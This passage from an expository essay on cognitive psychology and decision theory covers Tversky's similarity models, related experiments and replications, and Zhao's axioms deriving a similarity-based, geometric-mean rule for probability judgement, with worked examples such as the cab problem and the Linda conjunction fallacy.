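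The remaining two axioms, solvability and invariance, are more technical. Solvability requires a rich enough variety of objects, and invariance requires that equal steps in salience stay equal whether the features are common or distinctive. If judgements satisfy all five axioms, the contrast model reproduces the ranking for some f and some weights. Any test of the axioms also tests the researcher's list of features, because independence may hold for one list and fail for another.

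### Why direction matters

In the table, F is more similar to E than E is to F. The contrast model implies that

S(A,B) − S(B,A) = (α − β) × [f(B\A) − f(A\B)]

so similarity is asymmetric when the two weights differ and one object has more salient distinctive features than the other. Tversky expected α to be larger than β, because someone judging how similar a is to b concentrates on a. Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity*, give the example of a toy train. A real train has most of the toy's features, so the toy is quite similar to it, but the toy lacks many features of the real train. A circle is a better figure than an ellipse and therefore more salient, which makes the ellipse more similar to the circle than the circle is to the ellipse.

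Judgments of how similar two countries are can depend on which is named first. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea." Two groups of 77 then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with each pair in opposite orders for the two groups. Ratings were higher when the more prominent country came second, but the average difference was only 0.42 points on a 20-point scale.

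That effect is small, and a replication gives further reason for caution. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 published findings across many countries, including one from Tversky and Gati's chapter. For that finding, the effect was close to zero and in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Studies of Similarity*, an entry in an online register of replications.

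Tversky and Yoav Cohen measured similarity without ratings. They flashed pairs of block letters at 32 people, who had to decide whether each letter was the same as a standard they knew in advance. In some pairs, one letter contained all the lines of the other. People mistook the simpler letter for the fuller standard 17.1 per cent of the time, and the fuller letter for the simpler standard 12.4 per cent of the time.

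A model that equates similarity with distance cannot make A more similar to B than B is to A, because distance is the same in both directions. Carol Krumhansl still represented objects as points in a space, but made similarity depend also on how crowded the region around each point is. This allows asymmetry if the two regions are weighted unequally. Tversky himself thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings.

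Symmetry would be fatal to any index meant to replace conditional probability, because the index would never distinguish a conditional from its reverse.

### Why the contrast model cannot replace conditional probability

A theory of belief has to apply similarity to events, which are sets of possible outcomes rather than sets of features. When the contrast model is applied to events, the similarity of an event A to itself is θf(A), which is larger for larger events. Zhao rejects the model because every event has probability 1 given itself, whatever its size.

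A die roll shows that ranking events by similarity can put their probabilities in the wrong order. Suppose f counts outcomes and the weights are those in the table. "At most five" and "at least two" share four outcomes, and each has one that the other lacks, so the similarity of the first to the second is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. The similarity of "six" to "six" is 1. Someone who judged probability by similarity would therefore think "at most five" given "at least two" more probable than "six" given "six", although the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 1. Rescaling the similarities can't correct this, because it would keep them in the same order.

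Setting θ to zero would make every event equally similar to itself, but shared outcomes would add nothing to similarity. "One" would have a similarity of −1.5 to "two", while "at most four" would have a similarity of −3 to "at least three". The impossible pair would therefore rank as more similar than a pair with a probability of a half.

The ratio model does not have this problem, because it always gives an event a similarity of 1 to itself. If f is probability, setting α = 0 and β = 1 turns the model into P(A∩B)/P(B), the correct conditional probability of A given B. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 turns it into P(A∩B)/P(A), the reversed conditional. When the weights add up to 1, the model gives a weighted harmonic mean of the two conditionals. If Tversky's assumption that α exceeds β carries over from features to events, the reversed conditional would then get more weight than the correct one.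 Tversky gave no axioms for the ratio model, but Zhao supplies some for this case, although his main rule averages the two conditionals differently.

### The citizens of Florence

If people judge probability by similarity, anything that changes similarity should change probability judgements. Galesic, Goode and colleagues tested this with two effects that Tversky had found in comparisons of countries (*Using Tversky's contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments*, 2018).

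A well-known pair can be judged both more similar and more different than a lesser-known pair. Sixty-seven per cent of one group chose West and East Germany as more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, but 70 per cent of another group chose the two Germanies as more different. Tversky argued that people attend more to common features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive features when they judge difference, so a pair with many known features of both kinds can be chosen in both tasks.

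Similarity also depends on context. When students chose which of Sweden, Hungary and Poland was most similar to Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent did. Tversky thought that the new country changed how people grouped the others, and therefore which features mattered.

Galesic and colleagues described invented citizens of fifteenth-century Florence by their personality traits. In the first experiment, participants saw two pairs of citizens, one with six adjectives for each person and one with two. Some chose the pair whose members were more (or less) similar, and others chose the pair whose members were more (or less) likely to belong to the same family. If "more" and "less" were exact opposites, the shares choosing the detailed pair under the two wordings would add up to 100 per cent. In the second experiment, participants chose which of three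 citizens was most similar to a fourth, or most likely to be related to that person, and the researchers replaced one of the three to change the natural grouping.

| Result | Similarity | Same family |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the detailed pair as "more" | 49% | 53% |
| Chose the detailed pair as "less" | 62% | 65% |
| Sum | 111% | 118% |
| Average shift when one citizen changed | 22 points | 21 points |

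The two kinds of judgement moved together, as the heuristic predicts. But both effects could arise without similarity influencing judgements of probability. Everyone in a pretest had said that the detailed pairs "stand out more", and people may tend to pick whatever stands out. Galesic and colleagues mention Eldar Shafir's finding that people both choose and reject richly described options more often.

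The context effect also has a simpler explanation, which is that some people choose Norway instead of Sweden because the two are alike. When Evers and Lakens repeated Tversky's study in 2014, they found an average effect of 4.75 per cent, but this fell to a non-significant 0.41 per cent once they ruled out this kind of substitution. FORRT's *Features of similarity* lists the outcome as mixed. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues produced the opposite effect with spirals and lines, as adding an option slightly worse than an existing one made people choose the existing one more often.

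A question about the citizens unrelated to similarity would have helped to separate these explanations. Participants also had little information besides personality, since the introduction mentioned the number of families only once. Galesic and colleagues could not test asymmetry, because they found no pairs in which one citizen consistently stood out more than the other.

### How often similarity gives the right answer

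Most experiments on representativeness use problems in which resemblance and probability lead to different answers, so they cannot show how well the heuristic performs in general. Read and Grushka-Cockayne (2011), in *The similarity heuristic*, used randomly generated problems instead. In each problem, a roll of a virtual die determined which of two populations of 100 coloured rectangles to sample, with prior probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. A computer then drew 25 rectangles from that population with replacement.

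The 160 participants formed four groups. Two groups rated which population the sample was more similar to, and the other two guessed where it came from, with or without knowing the priors. Across the 120 problems, Read and Grushka-Cockayne compared how often different rules picked the true source:

| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person's similarity rating | 86% |
| Average similarity rating | 92% |
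| Higher likelihood, ignoring priors | 94% |
| Bayes' rule | 97% |

The similarity ratings did this without any information about the priors. But the population with the higher prior was the true source in 83 per cent of the problems, so someone who knew only the priors would have done nearly as well as a single rater.

Average similarity ratings correctly predicted 89 per cent of guesses by people who did not know the priors, and 86 per cent by those who did. Similarity and Bayes' rule usually favour the same population, so the ratings could predict guesses even if people never used similarity. But the ratings helped to predict guesses even after Read and Grushka-Cockayne controlled for the likelihoods and priors. People also took longest to guess when the sample was about equally similar to both populations.

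Knowing the priors did not improve accuracy, which was 86 per cent in both groups. People who knew them chose the population with the higher prior slightly more often, 76 per cent of the time against 71. They should have relied on the prior mainly when the sample resembled both populations equally, but they did not rely on it more in those cases.

In a 1974 experiment by Bar-Hillel, choosing a source by similarity gave the wrong answer about 90 per cent of the time. She had deliberately chosen charts for which similarity and probability disagreed, and Read and Grushka-Cockayne calculated that only 0.3 per cent of possible charts meet her requirements. Yet people seem to have judged in much the same way in her study and in theirs, which used random problems. The majority chose the same source by similarity as by probability in 24 of Bar-Hillel's 28 sets and in 114 of the 120 random problems.

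The heuristic's accuracy therefore depends on the problems people face. Read and Grushka-Cockayne illustrated this with two urns, one of which is nine times as probable as the other before five balls are drawn. They calculated how often someone who ignores these priors, and picks the urn with the higher likelihood, would be right. If the urns hold 60 and 40 per cent red balls, that person is right 68 per cent of the time, and someone who uses Bayes' rule is right 91 per cent of the time. If the urns hold 90 and 10 per cent red balls, both are right about 99 per cent of the time.

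Their real-life example of a hard case is the ivory-billed woodpecker, which looks much like the common pileated woodpecker and was last definitely seen in 1944. In the debate over reported sightings, even sceptics argued about the bird's size and wing pattern and said little about how unlikely it was that any were still alive.

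## Which axioms turn similarity into a rule for updating?

Similarity ratings can predict particular guesses, but a rule for updating must cover every pair of events, including pairs that no one has rated. Zhao derives such a rule from how a person ranks pairs of events by similarity. The notation (A,B) ≽ (C,D) means that the person finds A at least as similar to B as C is to D, while ≻ means "more similar" and ~ means "equally similar". If (A,B) ≽ (C,D), the person makes the mistake Kahneman and Tversky described and concludes that A given B is at least as probable as C given D. A single ranking therefore represents both similarity and judged probability.

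This starting point is compatible with Bayes' rule. Since Bernard Koopman's work in 1940, mathematicians have derived ordinary conditional probability from rankings of the same form. Suppes and Zanotti (1982), in *Necessary and Sufficient Qualitative Axioms for Conditional Probability*, explain that such a ranking has to involve four events because "A given B" is not itself an event, so a person cannot rank it the way they rank A and B. Bayesian and similarity-based theories can share this ranking and differ only in the conditions they place on it.

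Zhao first makes some basic assumptions. The person can compare any two pairs of events by similarity, and these comparisons are transitive. Every event is maximally similar to itself. Two events are minimally similar exactly when their overlap is null, meaning the person treats it as impossible. At least one pair must lie between these extremes.

### Three parts of a pair

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 20 fit a description, 50 belong to some category, such as a profession, and 10 do both. Let A be the event that a randomly chosen person belongs to the category, and B the event that this person fits the description.

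| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Only in A (in the category, do not fit) | 40 |
| In both | 10 |
| Only in B (fit, not in the category) | 10 |
| In neither | 40 |

The axioms concern the first three groups. The notation ⟨P, X, Q⟩ describes a pair of events, A and B, where P is the part only in A, X is the overlap and Q is the part only in B. As in Tversky's contrast model, the overlap makes the events more similar and the unshared parts make them less so.

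### Comparing overlaps

Take two pairs that have the same unshared parts but different overlaps, X and Y. Additivity requires that adding the same outcomes Z to both overlaps leave the ranking unchanged:

⟨P, X, Q⟩ ≽ ⟨P, Y, Q⟩ exactly when ⟨P, X∪Z, Q⟩ ≽ ⟨P, Y∪Z, Q⟩

where Z has nothing in common with the other sets. If Y is empty, its pair has the lowest possible similarity, so the pair with overlap X ranks at least as high. Adding Z to both overlaps then shows that enlarging an overlap from Z to X∪Z never makes two events less similar.

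Separability requires that the order of two overlaps not depend on the unshared parts around them:

if ⟨P, X, Q⟩ ≻ ⟨P, Y, Q⟩, then ⟨P′, X, Q′⟩ ≻ ⟨P′, Y, Q′⟩

unless both of the new pairs are maximally similar. The exception is needed because P′ and Q′ may be empty, in which case each pair compares an event with itself. Otherwise, someone for whom ten shared members add more similarity than five when the category has 40 other members must also think so when it has 20.

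### Two technical axioms

Narens (2003), in *A theory of belief*, separates substantive axioms, which describe the structure of belief, from richness axioms, which guarantee that there are enough events for the description to work. Nonatomicity is a richness axiom. It requires that when one pair is more similar than another, a person can find something in between by shrinking one part of a pair. Formally, if ⟨P′, X, Q′⟩ ≻ ⟨P, Y, Q⟩, and if changing P can make the less similar pair more similar, then P has a subset P* for which

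⟨P′, X, Q′⟩ ≻ ⟨P*, Y, Q⟩ ≻ ⟨P, Y, Q⟩

Parallel conditions apply to shrinking Q in the less similar pair and X in the more similar one.

A list of 100 people cannot satisfy this axiom, because no group is larger than ten people and smaller than eleven. Adding a spinning pointer that can stop at any angle would supply the missing events. Without them, a ranking may not fit any probability, even if it obeys the usual axioms for comparing events. Kraft and colleagues showed in 1959 that this can happen with as few as five possible outcomes.

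Monotone continuity rules out sudden jumps in the limit of an infinite sequence. If each of the overlaps X₁, X₂, … contains the next, and ⟨P, Xₙ, Q⟩ ≽ ⟨P′, X′, Q′⟩ for every n, then the ranking must also hold when the overlap is the intersection of all the Xₙ. Similarly, if Pₙ and Qₙ shrink in this way and ⟨P′, X′, Q′⟩ ≽ ⟨Pₙ, X, Qₙ⟩ for every n, the ranking must also hold when Pₙ and Qₙ are replaced by their respective intersections.

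The axiom needs a small repair because Zhao allows pairs in which one event is null. As B shrinks inside A toward a null event, the probability of A given B stays at 1, but Zhao's convention sets it to 0 when B is null. Bayes' rule would therefore violate the axiom, although Zhao intends every axiom to be consistent with Bayes' rule. Excluding pairs that contain a null event solves the problem.

### Scale invariance

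Scale invariance concerns merging two separate pairs of events that have the same proportions. Suppose the six parts P, X, Q, P′, X′ and Q′ do not overlap. Then

if ⟨P, X, Q⟩ ~ ⟨P′, X′, Q′⟩ and ⟨∅, X, Q⟩ ~ ⟨∅, X′, Q′⟩, then ⟨P∪P′, X∪X′, Q∪Q′⟩ ~ ⟨P, X, Q⟩

where ∅ is the empty set. For a Bayesian, this means that if half of the people who fit the description belong to the category in each of two towns, then half of them do in the two towns combined.

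The condition about ⟨∅, X, Q⟩ matters for people who do not follow Bayes' rule. Suppose someone judges similarity by averaging the correct and the reversed conditional. In one town, ten people are in both A and B and ten are only in B, so the conditionals are 0.5 and 1. In another town, ten are in both and ten are only in A, so the conditionals are 1 and 0.5. The average is 0.75 in each town. When the towns are combined, 20 people are in both, ten are only in A and ten are only in B, so the average falls to 0.67. The condition keeps the axiom from applying here, because the two towns' averages no longer match once the people only in A are removed.

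### Monotonicity

Monotonicity links the three parts and is what allows departures from Bayes' rule. If an event adds more similarity than another when it is the overlap, it must also take away at least as much when it is an unshared part. Formally,

if ⟨P, X, Q⟩ ≽ ⟨P, Y, Q⟩, then ⟨P, Q, Y⟩ ≽ ⟨P, Q, X⟩ and ⟨Y, P, Q⟩ ≽ ⟨X, P, Q⟩

On the right-hand side, X and Y have moved from the overlap to an unshared part, and Q or P has become the overlap. If X adds strictly more similarity than Y when it is the overlap, and Q is not null, then X must also reduce similarity strictly more than Y when it is the part only in B. Zhao does not require this for the part only in A, because Bayes' rule does not depend on that part.

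Suppose Y is empty. An empty overlap gives the lowest similarity, so the "if" condition always holds, and the axiom implies ⟨∅, P, Q⟩ ≽ ⟨X, P, Q⟩. This means that giving A extra members outside B can never make A more similar to B.

Return to the 100 people, and let the category have either no members who do not fit the description or 40 of them:

| Members of A outside B | Probability of A given B | Probability of B given A |
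|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1 |
| 40 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/50 = 0.2 |

The correct answer is 0.5 in both cases, because the 40 additional members are not among the 20 people who fit the description. Someone judging by resemblance may still give a lower answer in the second case, since most members of the larger category do not fit the description. Monotonicity allows the answer to fall or stay the same but not to rise.

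### Judgements depend on two conditionals

Zhao's Theorem 1 states that a ranking with these properties satisfies the six axioms if and only if there are a nonatomic probability μ and a function f such that

(A,B) ≽ (C,D) exactly when f(μ(A|B), μ(B|A)) ≥ f(μ(C|D), μ(D|C))

The last term in Zhao's text is μ(C|D), a misprint for μ(D|C). An event is null exactly when it has probability 0 under μ. The function f is nondecreasing in each conditional, continuous when both are positive, and strictly increasing in the correct conditional whenever the reversed one is positive.

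So the person may give the reversed conditional no weight, as a Bayesian does, but can never ignore the correct one. Within these limits, the theorem allows f to take different forms, so one person might take a simple average of the two conditionals and another might multiply them. Zhao needs a further condition to narrow f down to a weighted geometric mean.

Corollary 1 identifies μ with the person's beliefs before any evidence. If Ω is the event that includes every possible outcome, then

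μ(A) ≥ μ(B) exactly when (A,Ω) ≽ (B,Ω)

Every event is a subset of Ω, so the reversed conditional, the probability of Ω given the event, is always 1 and cannot distort the comparison. The similarity error therefore disappears when the person has no evidence.

According to Theorem 2, a given ranking is compatible with only one μ. Any two candidates for μ would have to rank unconditional events the same way, and a nonatomic probability shares its ranking with no other probability. An experimenter could therefore work out μ from questions that give no evidence, then use conditional questions to learn about f.

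The function f is less definite. Replacing it with its square, for instance, changes the numbers but keeps the same ranking. The theory therefore predicts which of two answers a person will find more probable, but not the numerical probability they will state.

Corollary 2 shows what restores Bayes' rule. Zhao adds Axiom B, which requires that the part only in A make no difference:

⟨∅, X, Q⟩ ~ ⟨P, X, Q⟩

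A ranking satisfies the six axioms and Axiom B if and only if the person ranks pairs by the correct conditional probability μ(A|B). Under the six axioms, people therefore depart from Bayes' rule only because they care about members of A that the evidence has ruled out.

Averaging the two conditional probabilities can violate an axiom that Suppes and Zanotti use for conditional probability. In terms of events, the axiom requires that people who rank C above D given some evidence also rank "C and the evidence" above "D and the evidence" before learning anything. Suppose that 20 people fit a description, of whom ten are accountants and nine are beekeepers, with no one in both professions. Another 40 accountants do not fit it, and there are no other beekeepers. Someone who averages the probability of the profession given the description with the probability of the description given the profession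 gets 0.35 for "accountant" and about 0.73 for "beekeeper", so judges a person who fits to be more probably a beekeeper. Yet the same person agrees that there are more accountants who fit the description than beekeepers who fit it, which is the opposite of the ranking the axiom requires.

### How the proof works

The proof has to construct μ from judgements of similarity alone. Zhao begins by ranking events X and Y inside a larger event G according to which pair the person judges more similar, ⟨∅, X, not-G⟩ or ⟨∅, Y, not-G⟩. In both pairs, nothing lies only in A and not-G lies only in B, so any difference in similarity comes from the shared parts, X and Y. Leonard Savage and Cesáreo Villegas had already found conditions under which exactly one nonatomic probability reproduces a ranking of events. Additivity, nonatomicity and monotone continuity ensure that the ranking inside G meets those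 conditions.

Zhao then combines these local rankings into one that covers all events. To compare any two events X and Y, the proof pairs each with an equally probable unshared part. This is difficult when X and Y together include almost every outcome, because too little is left to serve as the unshared part. Scale invariance solves this, because it implies that all three parts can shrink in proportion without changing similarity. The result of Savage and Villegas then applies to the combined ranking and gives μ.

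Once μ exists, monotonicity and separability imply that similarity depends only on the probabilities of the three parts. To turn the similarity ranking into numbers, Zhao uses a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. The theorem requires a countable set of pairs that is dense enough to separate any two pairs of unequal similarity. Pairs whose parts have rational probabilities, such as 1/7 or 3/10, provide such a set.

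The result is an index h(p, x, q), where p, x and q are the probabilities of the three parts. Zhao makes h continuous by removing any jumps. Scale invariance means that multiplying all three probabilities by the same factor leaves h unchanged, so only their proportions matter. Two ratios fix those proportions, and Zhao uses μ(A|B) = x/(x+q) and μ(B|A) = x/(x+p).

### Are unconditional beliefs correct?

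The axioms guarantee that unconditional beliefs are coherent, but coherent beliefs can be wrong. Zhao argues that μ is correct if people rank unconditional events correctly or if an experimenter has told them the probabilities, as often happens. The cab problem supplies every number. In the study of engineers and lawyers, however, participants learned only how many of each there were and had to guess how many engineers enjoy mathematical puzzles.

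If μ is correct, it is also correct about such combinations, so the theory does not allow for false stereotypes. Someone who overestimates how many librarians are shy has a mistaken μ, and their error in judging Steve comes partly from the stereotype and partly from reversing the conditional.

The evidence on unconditional beliefs is mixed. Almost everyone respected the conjunction rule when they judged Linda without her description, as Corollary 1 predicts. But most people broke it when they estimated percentages in the health survey question, which also gives no evidence to compare with the answer. Under Corollary 1, a conjunction can never be judged more likely than one of its parts in such a case, so no choice of μ and f can produce those answers.

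Narens discusses experiments in which people know that exactly one of two events occurs, but give the events probabilities that do not add up to 1. This alone does not contradict Zhao's theory, which predicts only rankings. The support theory of Tversky and Derek Koehler poses a more serious difficulty, because in it, listing an event's parts can make the event seem more probable. In Zhao's theory, a person ranks events, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same rank.

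Narens weakens the theory of conditional probability differently, by dropping an axiom called binary symmetry. If someone thinks heads and tails are equally likely, and thinks two unknown tennis players are equally likely to win, binary symmetry requires them to believe in heads exactly as strongly as in a win for either player. Narens allows the belief about the players to be weaker, because it rests on ignorance. A person in Zhao's model cannot make this distinction, because the correct conditional is 0.5 and the reversed conditional is 1 in both cases.

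### Testing monotonicity

An experimenter could test monotonicity by changing how many members of A lie outside B. With the numbers from the 100-person example, three ways of judging give different patterns:

| How the person judges A given B | No members outside B | 40 members outside B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of correct and reversed conditionals | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Halfway between base rate and Bayes' rule | 0.30 | 0.50 |

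Only people who stay too close to the base rate violate the axiom. They judge the larger category more probable because the base rate has risen from 10 to 50 per cent. Edwards reported this kind of cautious updating, so the axiom excludes a real possibility. If judgements do not change, they are consistent with both monotonicity and Bayes' rule.

Adding 40 people to the category also removes 40 from the group who are in neither A nor B. The experimenter therefore needs a control condition that changes only the number in neither, for instance from 80 to 800, which Theorem 1 implies should make no difference. Another problem is that many participants may simply count if they can read off that ten of the 20 who fit are in the category. Learning from one case at a time, as in Gluck and Bower's study of diseases, would make counting harder, but the experimenter would then have to check that participants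 had learned the frequencies correctly.

The form of the question also limits what a study can detect. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) analyses judgements about cues and outcomes, which correspond here to descriptions and categories. If people choose between two outcomes for the same cue, the frequency of the cue cancels out, so their choices cannot show whether they correct for it. Ratings can show this, and so can choices between two cues whose frequencies differ. A choice between two categories for one description is therefore enough for the simple test of monotonicity, but additivity and separability require comparisons across descriptions.

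It is well established that people rate a cue and an outcome as more strongly associated when the outcome is common. Most studies of this effect do not test monotonicity, although their results can seem to contradict it. As Shavit notes, they hold fixed the difference between the outcome's probability with and without the cue, often at zero. Suppose 20 people out of 100 have the cue, and the cue makes no difference to the outcome. If the outcome's frequency rises from 10 to 50 per cent, its correct probability given the cue also rises, from 0.1 to 0.5, while the probability of the cue given the outcome stays at 0.2. Theorem 1 then predicts a higher judgement, which is consistent with the finding.

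Research on how people judge associations gives some support to the idea that two conditionals are enough. In 2007 Masasi Hattori and Mike Oaksford proposed that people judge how strongly two things go together by the square root of the product of the two conditionals. This formula ignores cases in which neither thing occurs. According to Shavit, it performed best of 41 models on past data and new experiments. But a separate comparison the same year found that a rule weighing confirming against disconfirming cases fitted as well as any rival. Participants also judged associations rather than probabilities, and the two kinds of judgment need not follow the same rule.

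### Resemblance reduced to overlap

In Zhao's theory, the events in one pair are as similar to each other as the events in another pair whenever the three parts of each pair have the same probabilities, whatever the events are about. Librarians and people who are shy and tidy would be as similar as people born in spring and people with a cold if those probabilities matched. The traits that make Steve seem like a librarian matter only because of how often they occur among librarians and other people.

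Overlap can still explain some cases that seem to depend on more than frequency, such as why HTHTHTHT looks less like the result of a fair coin than HHTHTTTH does. Suppose one sequence in a hundred comes from a machine that strictly alternates, starting with heads half the time, and the rest come from a fair coin. The probability that the coin produced HTHTHTHT is then about 44 per cent, while HHTHTTTH must have come from the coin. This lower reversed conditional can make the alternating sequence seem less similar to a fair coin's output. The explanation requires people to have some such alternative in mind.

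Overlap cannot explain why irrelevant evidence would change which category seems more probable. A description that is equally common in every category has the same reversed conditional for each, so the person ranks the categories by their base rates. Conlon and Kwon (2026), in *Beliefs from Cues*, model beliefs that respond to irrelevant cues. They ask people to judge similarity and find that beliefs shift systematically with measures based on those judgements.

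Similarity can also have a more limited role. *Conservative Updating* (2021) ranks signals by how representative they are of underlying states, but keeps this ranking separate from beliefs. People underreact less to signals they find more representative. In Zhao's theory, the rankings by similarity and by judged probability must be identical, so the high correlations between the two for Tom W. and Linda support its starting assumption. These correlations do not show that similarity is only overlap. Testing that would require comparing pairs of events that have the same frequencies but differ in how well their content matches.

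## What biases does the similarity-based rule predict?

Under the six axioms, a person's judgement depends on the correct conditional probability and the reversed one. The axioms allow many ways of combining the two, and each would lead to different errors. Zhao narrows the choice with a further condition called robustness.

Robustness concerns events that have nothing to do with the question. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, as with a person's profession and the toss of a coin. Take two hypotheses, A and A′, and some evidence B, and let C be an event that is independent of all three and of every combination of them. A ranking is robust if, whenever (A,B) ≽ (A′,B), the order stays the same after C joins both hypotheses and after C joins the evidence:

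with C in the hypotheses, (A∩C,B) ≽ (A′∩C,B)

with C in the evidence, (A,B∩C) ≽ (A′,B∩C)

Suppose someone reads a description and judges "nurse" at least as probable as "potter". The first condition requires them to judge "nurse, and the coin lands heads" at least as probable as "potter, and the coin lands heads". The second condition requires them to keep the same ranking of "nurse" and "potter" if they also learn that the coin landed heads.

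Zhao's Theorem 3 takes a ranking of the kind that Theorem 1 describes. Such a ranking is robust if and only if there is a number α, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that the person ranks pairs of events by

S(A,B) = μ(A|B)^α · μ(B|A)^(1−α)

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two conditionals, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas form. At α = 1 it equals the correct conditional, so the person is Bayesian. As α falls, the reversed conditional gains weight, and near 0 the person relies on it almost completely. α cannot be 0, because under Theorem 1 the correct conditional always has positive weight. Only one value of α fits a given ranking.

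### Why independence leads to a geometric mean

Adding the coin toss to the hypothesis halves only the correct conditional, while adding it to the evidence halves only the reversed one. Robustness therefore requires that multiplying either conditional by the same factor for both hypotheses never change their order.

Suppose a population has 60 nurses and 8 potters, and 20 people fit a description, including 12 of the nurses and 4 of the potters. The correct conditionals are 0.6 for "nurse" and 0.2 for "potter", and the reversed conditionals are 0.2 and 0.5. The table compares three equally weighted averages of each occupation's correct and reversed conditionals. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals.

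| Average (nurse / potter) | Description only | Heads added to each hypothesis | Heads added to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Harmonic | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.22 |
| Geometric | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.22 |

"Nurse" starts ahead of "potter" under all three averages. "Potter" moves ahead under the arithmetic mean when the coin toss is added to the hypotheses, and under the harmonic mean when the coin toss is added to the evidence. The order stays the same under the geometric mean in both cases, because the coin toss halves one factor in each product and so halves both products.

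Logarithms show why no other kind of average works. Multiplying a conditional by a factor shifts its logarithm by a fixed distance. If such shifts never change which of two pairs is more similar, the lines that join equally similar pairs on a logarithmic scale must be straight and parallel, and α determines their slope.

Zhao's proof uses Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 theorem about choice under uncertainty. He treats each pair of events as a gamble with two states, one in which B caused A and one in which A caused B. The prize is the correct conditional in the first state and the reversed conditional in the second. The theorem then implies that the person maximises expected utility, where the utility of a prize is its logarithm and α is the probability of the first state. The causal story is only an interpretation, and the formula does not require people to think about causes.

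### Tversky's ratio model is a harmonic mean

Tversky's ratio model gives the second average in the table. Write a for the weight on features that only A has and b for the weight on features that only B has, and let probability measure how salient a set of outcomes is. If a + b = 1, the denominator of the model simplifies:

μ(A∩B) + a[μ(A) − μ(A∩B)] + b[μ(B) − μ(A∩B)] = aμ(A) + bμ(B)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the overlap then gives

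S(A,B) = μ(A∩B) / [aμ(A) + bμ(B)] = 1 / [a/μ(B|A) + b/μ(A|B)]

which is a weighted harmonic mean with weight b on the correct conditional.

Zhao derives this version by replacing robustness with another condition. If two pairs of events have the same overlap, adding the same new outcomes to the corresponding parts of both pairs must not change which pair is more similar. He also proves a general theorem that gives each kind of average, including the arithmetic mean, its own condition. Theorem 1 is compatible with all of these averages, so the case for the geometric mean depends on robustness.

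### Base rates

To see what the geometric mean does to base rates, replace μ(A|B) with μ(B|A) × μ(A) / μ(B), as Bayes' rule allows. This gives

S(A,B) = μ(B|A) · [μ(A)/μ(B)]^α

Dividing by the same expression for a rival hypothesis A′ cancels μ(B):

S(A,B) / S(A′,B) = [μ(B|A)/μ(B|A′)] × [μ(A)/μ(A′)]^α

The likelihood ratio keeps its full weight, while the exponent α moves the prior odds closer to 1. So α measures how much a person neglects base rates. If the ratio is above 1, the person judges A more probable than A′.

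In the cab problem, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the prior odds of blue to green are 15 to 85:

| α | Prior odds raised to α | S for blue ÷ S for green | Judged more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.71 | Green |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.00 | About equal |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.68 | Blue |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 3.36 | Blue |
| Near 0 | 1 | 4 | Blue |

The break-even weight on the correct conditional is ln 4 / ln(85/15), or about 0.80. A person who gives the reversed conditional more than about a fifth of the weight will therefore judge that the cab was blue. With the harmonic mean, the break-even weight is similar, at about 0.84.

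The cab problem does not involve resemblance in the everyday sense. Zhao admits this but points out that, by his definition, "the cab was blue" is more similar to "the witness said blue" than "the cab was green" is. For example, at α = 0.5 the two similarities are 0.58 and 0.34.

Zhao also mentions legal cases in which someone argues that the defendant is almost certainly guilty because the evidence would be very unlikely if the defendant were innocent. Imagine a forensic test that always matches the culprit and matches one innocent person in 10,000. If the culprit is one of about a million people, roughly 100 innocent people would match, so the correct odds of guilt are 1 to 100. With α = 0.5, the rule treats the prior odds of 1 to a million as 1 to a thousand, and so favors guilt by a factor of ten. A person following the rule wrongly favors guilt if α is below about 0.67.

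The rule ranks two hypotheses wrongly only when the evidence favours one and the base rate favours the other. If both favour the same hypothesis, or if the base rates are equal, a person ranks them as a Bayesian would, whatever the value of α.

### A part that seems more probable than the whole

A part cannot have a higher base rate than the whole, so someone who neglects base rates may favour the part. Let X lie inside Y, as feminist bank tellers do inside bank tellers, and let D be the description. Since μ(X)/μ(Y) is simply μ(X|Y), the person judges X more probable than Y when

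[μ(D|X)/μ(D|Y)] × μ(X|Y)^α > 1

The likelihood ratio here equals μ(X|Y∩D) / μ(X|Y). That is the share of X among members of Y who fit the description, divided by its share among all members of Y. Substituting this gives

μ(X|Y∩D) > μ(X|Y)^(1−α)

For a Bayesian, the right-hand side is 1, so the inequality never holds. As α approaches 0, the right-hand side approaches μ(X|Y). In the limit, the person makes the error whenever X is more common among members of Y who fit the description than among all members of Y.

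Suppose 1,000 people are bank tellers, and 100 of them are active feminists. Ten of the bank tellers fit Linda's description, and six of those ten are feminists. In the whole population, 500 people fit the description.

| | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Number who fit the description | 10 | 6 |
| Probability of the category given the description | 0.020 | 0.012 |
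| Probability of the description given the category | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| S at α = 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.027 |

The two shares in the inequality are 0.6 and 0.1. The person judges "feminist bank teller" more probable if 0.6 > 0.1^(1−α), which holds when α is below about 0.78. The 500 people who fit the description affect both values of S equally, so they do not change the comparison.

By the same inequality, "feminist" also ranks above "feminist bank teller". Here Y is the set of feminists, and the description presumably makes bank tellers rarer among them. The left-hand side is therefore smaller than μ(X|Y), which is at most the right-hand side. The predicted order is "feminist", then "feminist bank teller", then "bank teller", as Tversky and Kahneman had expected.

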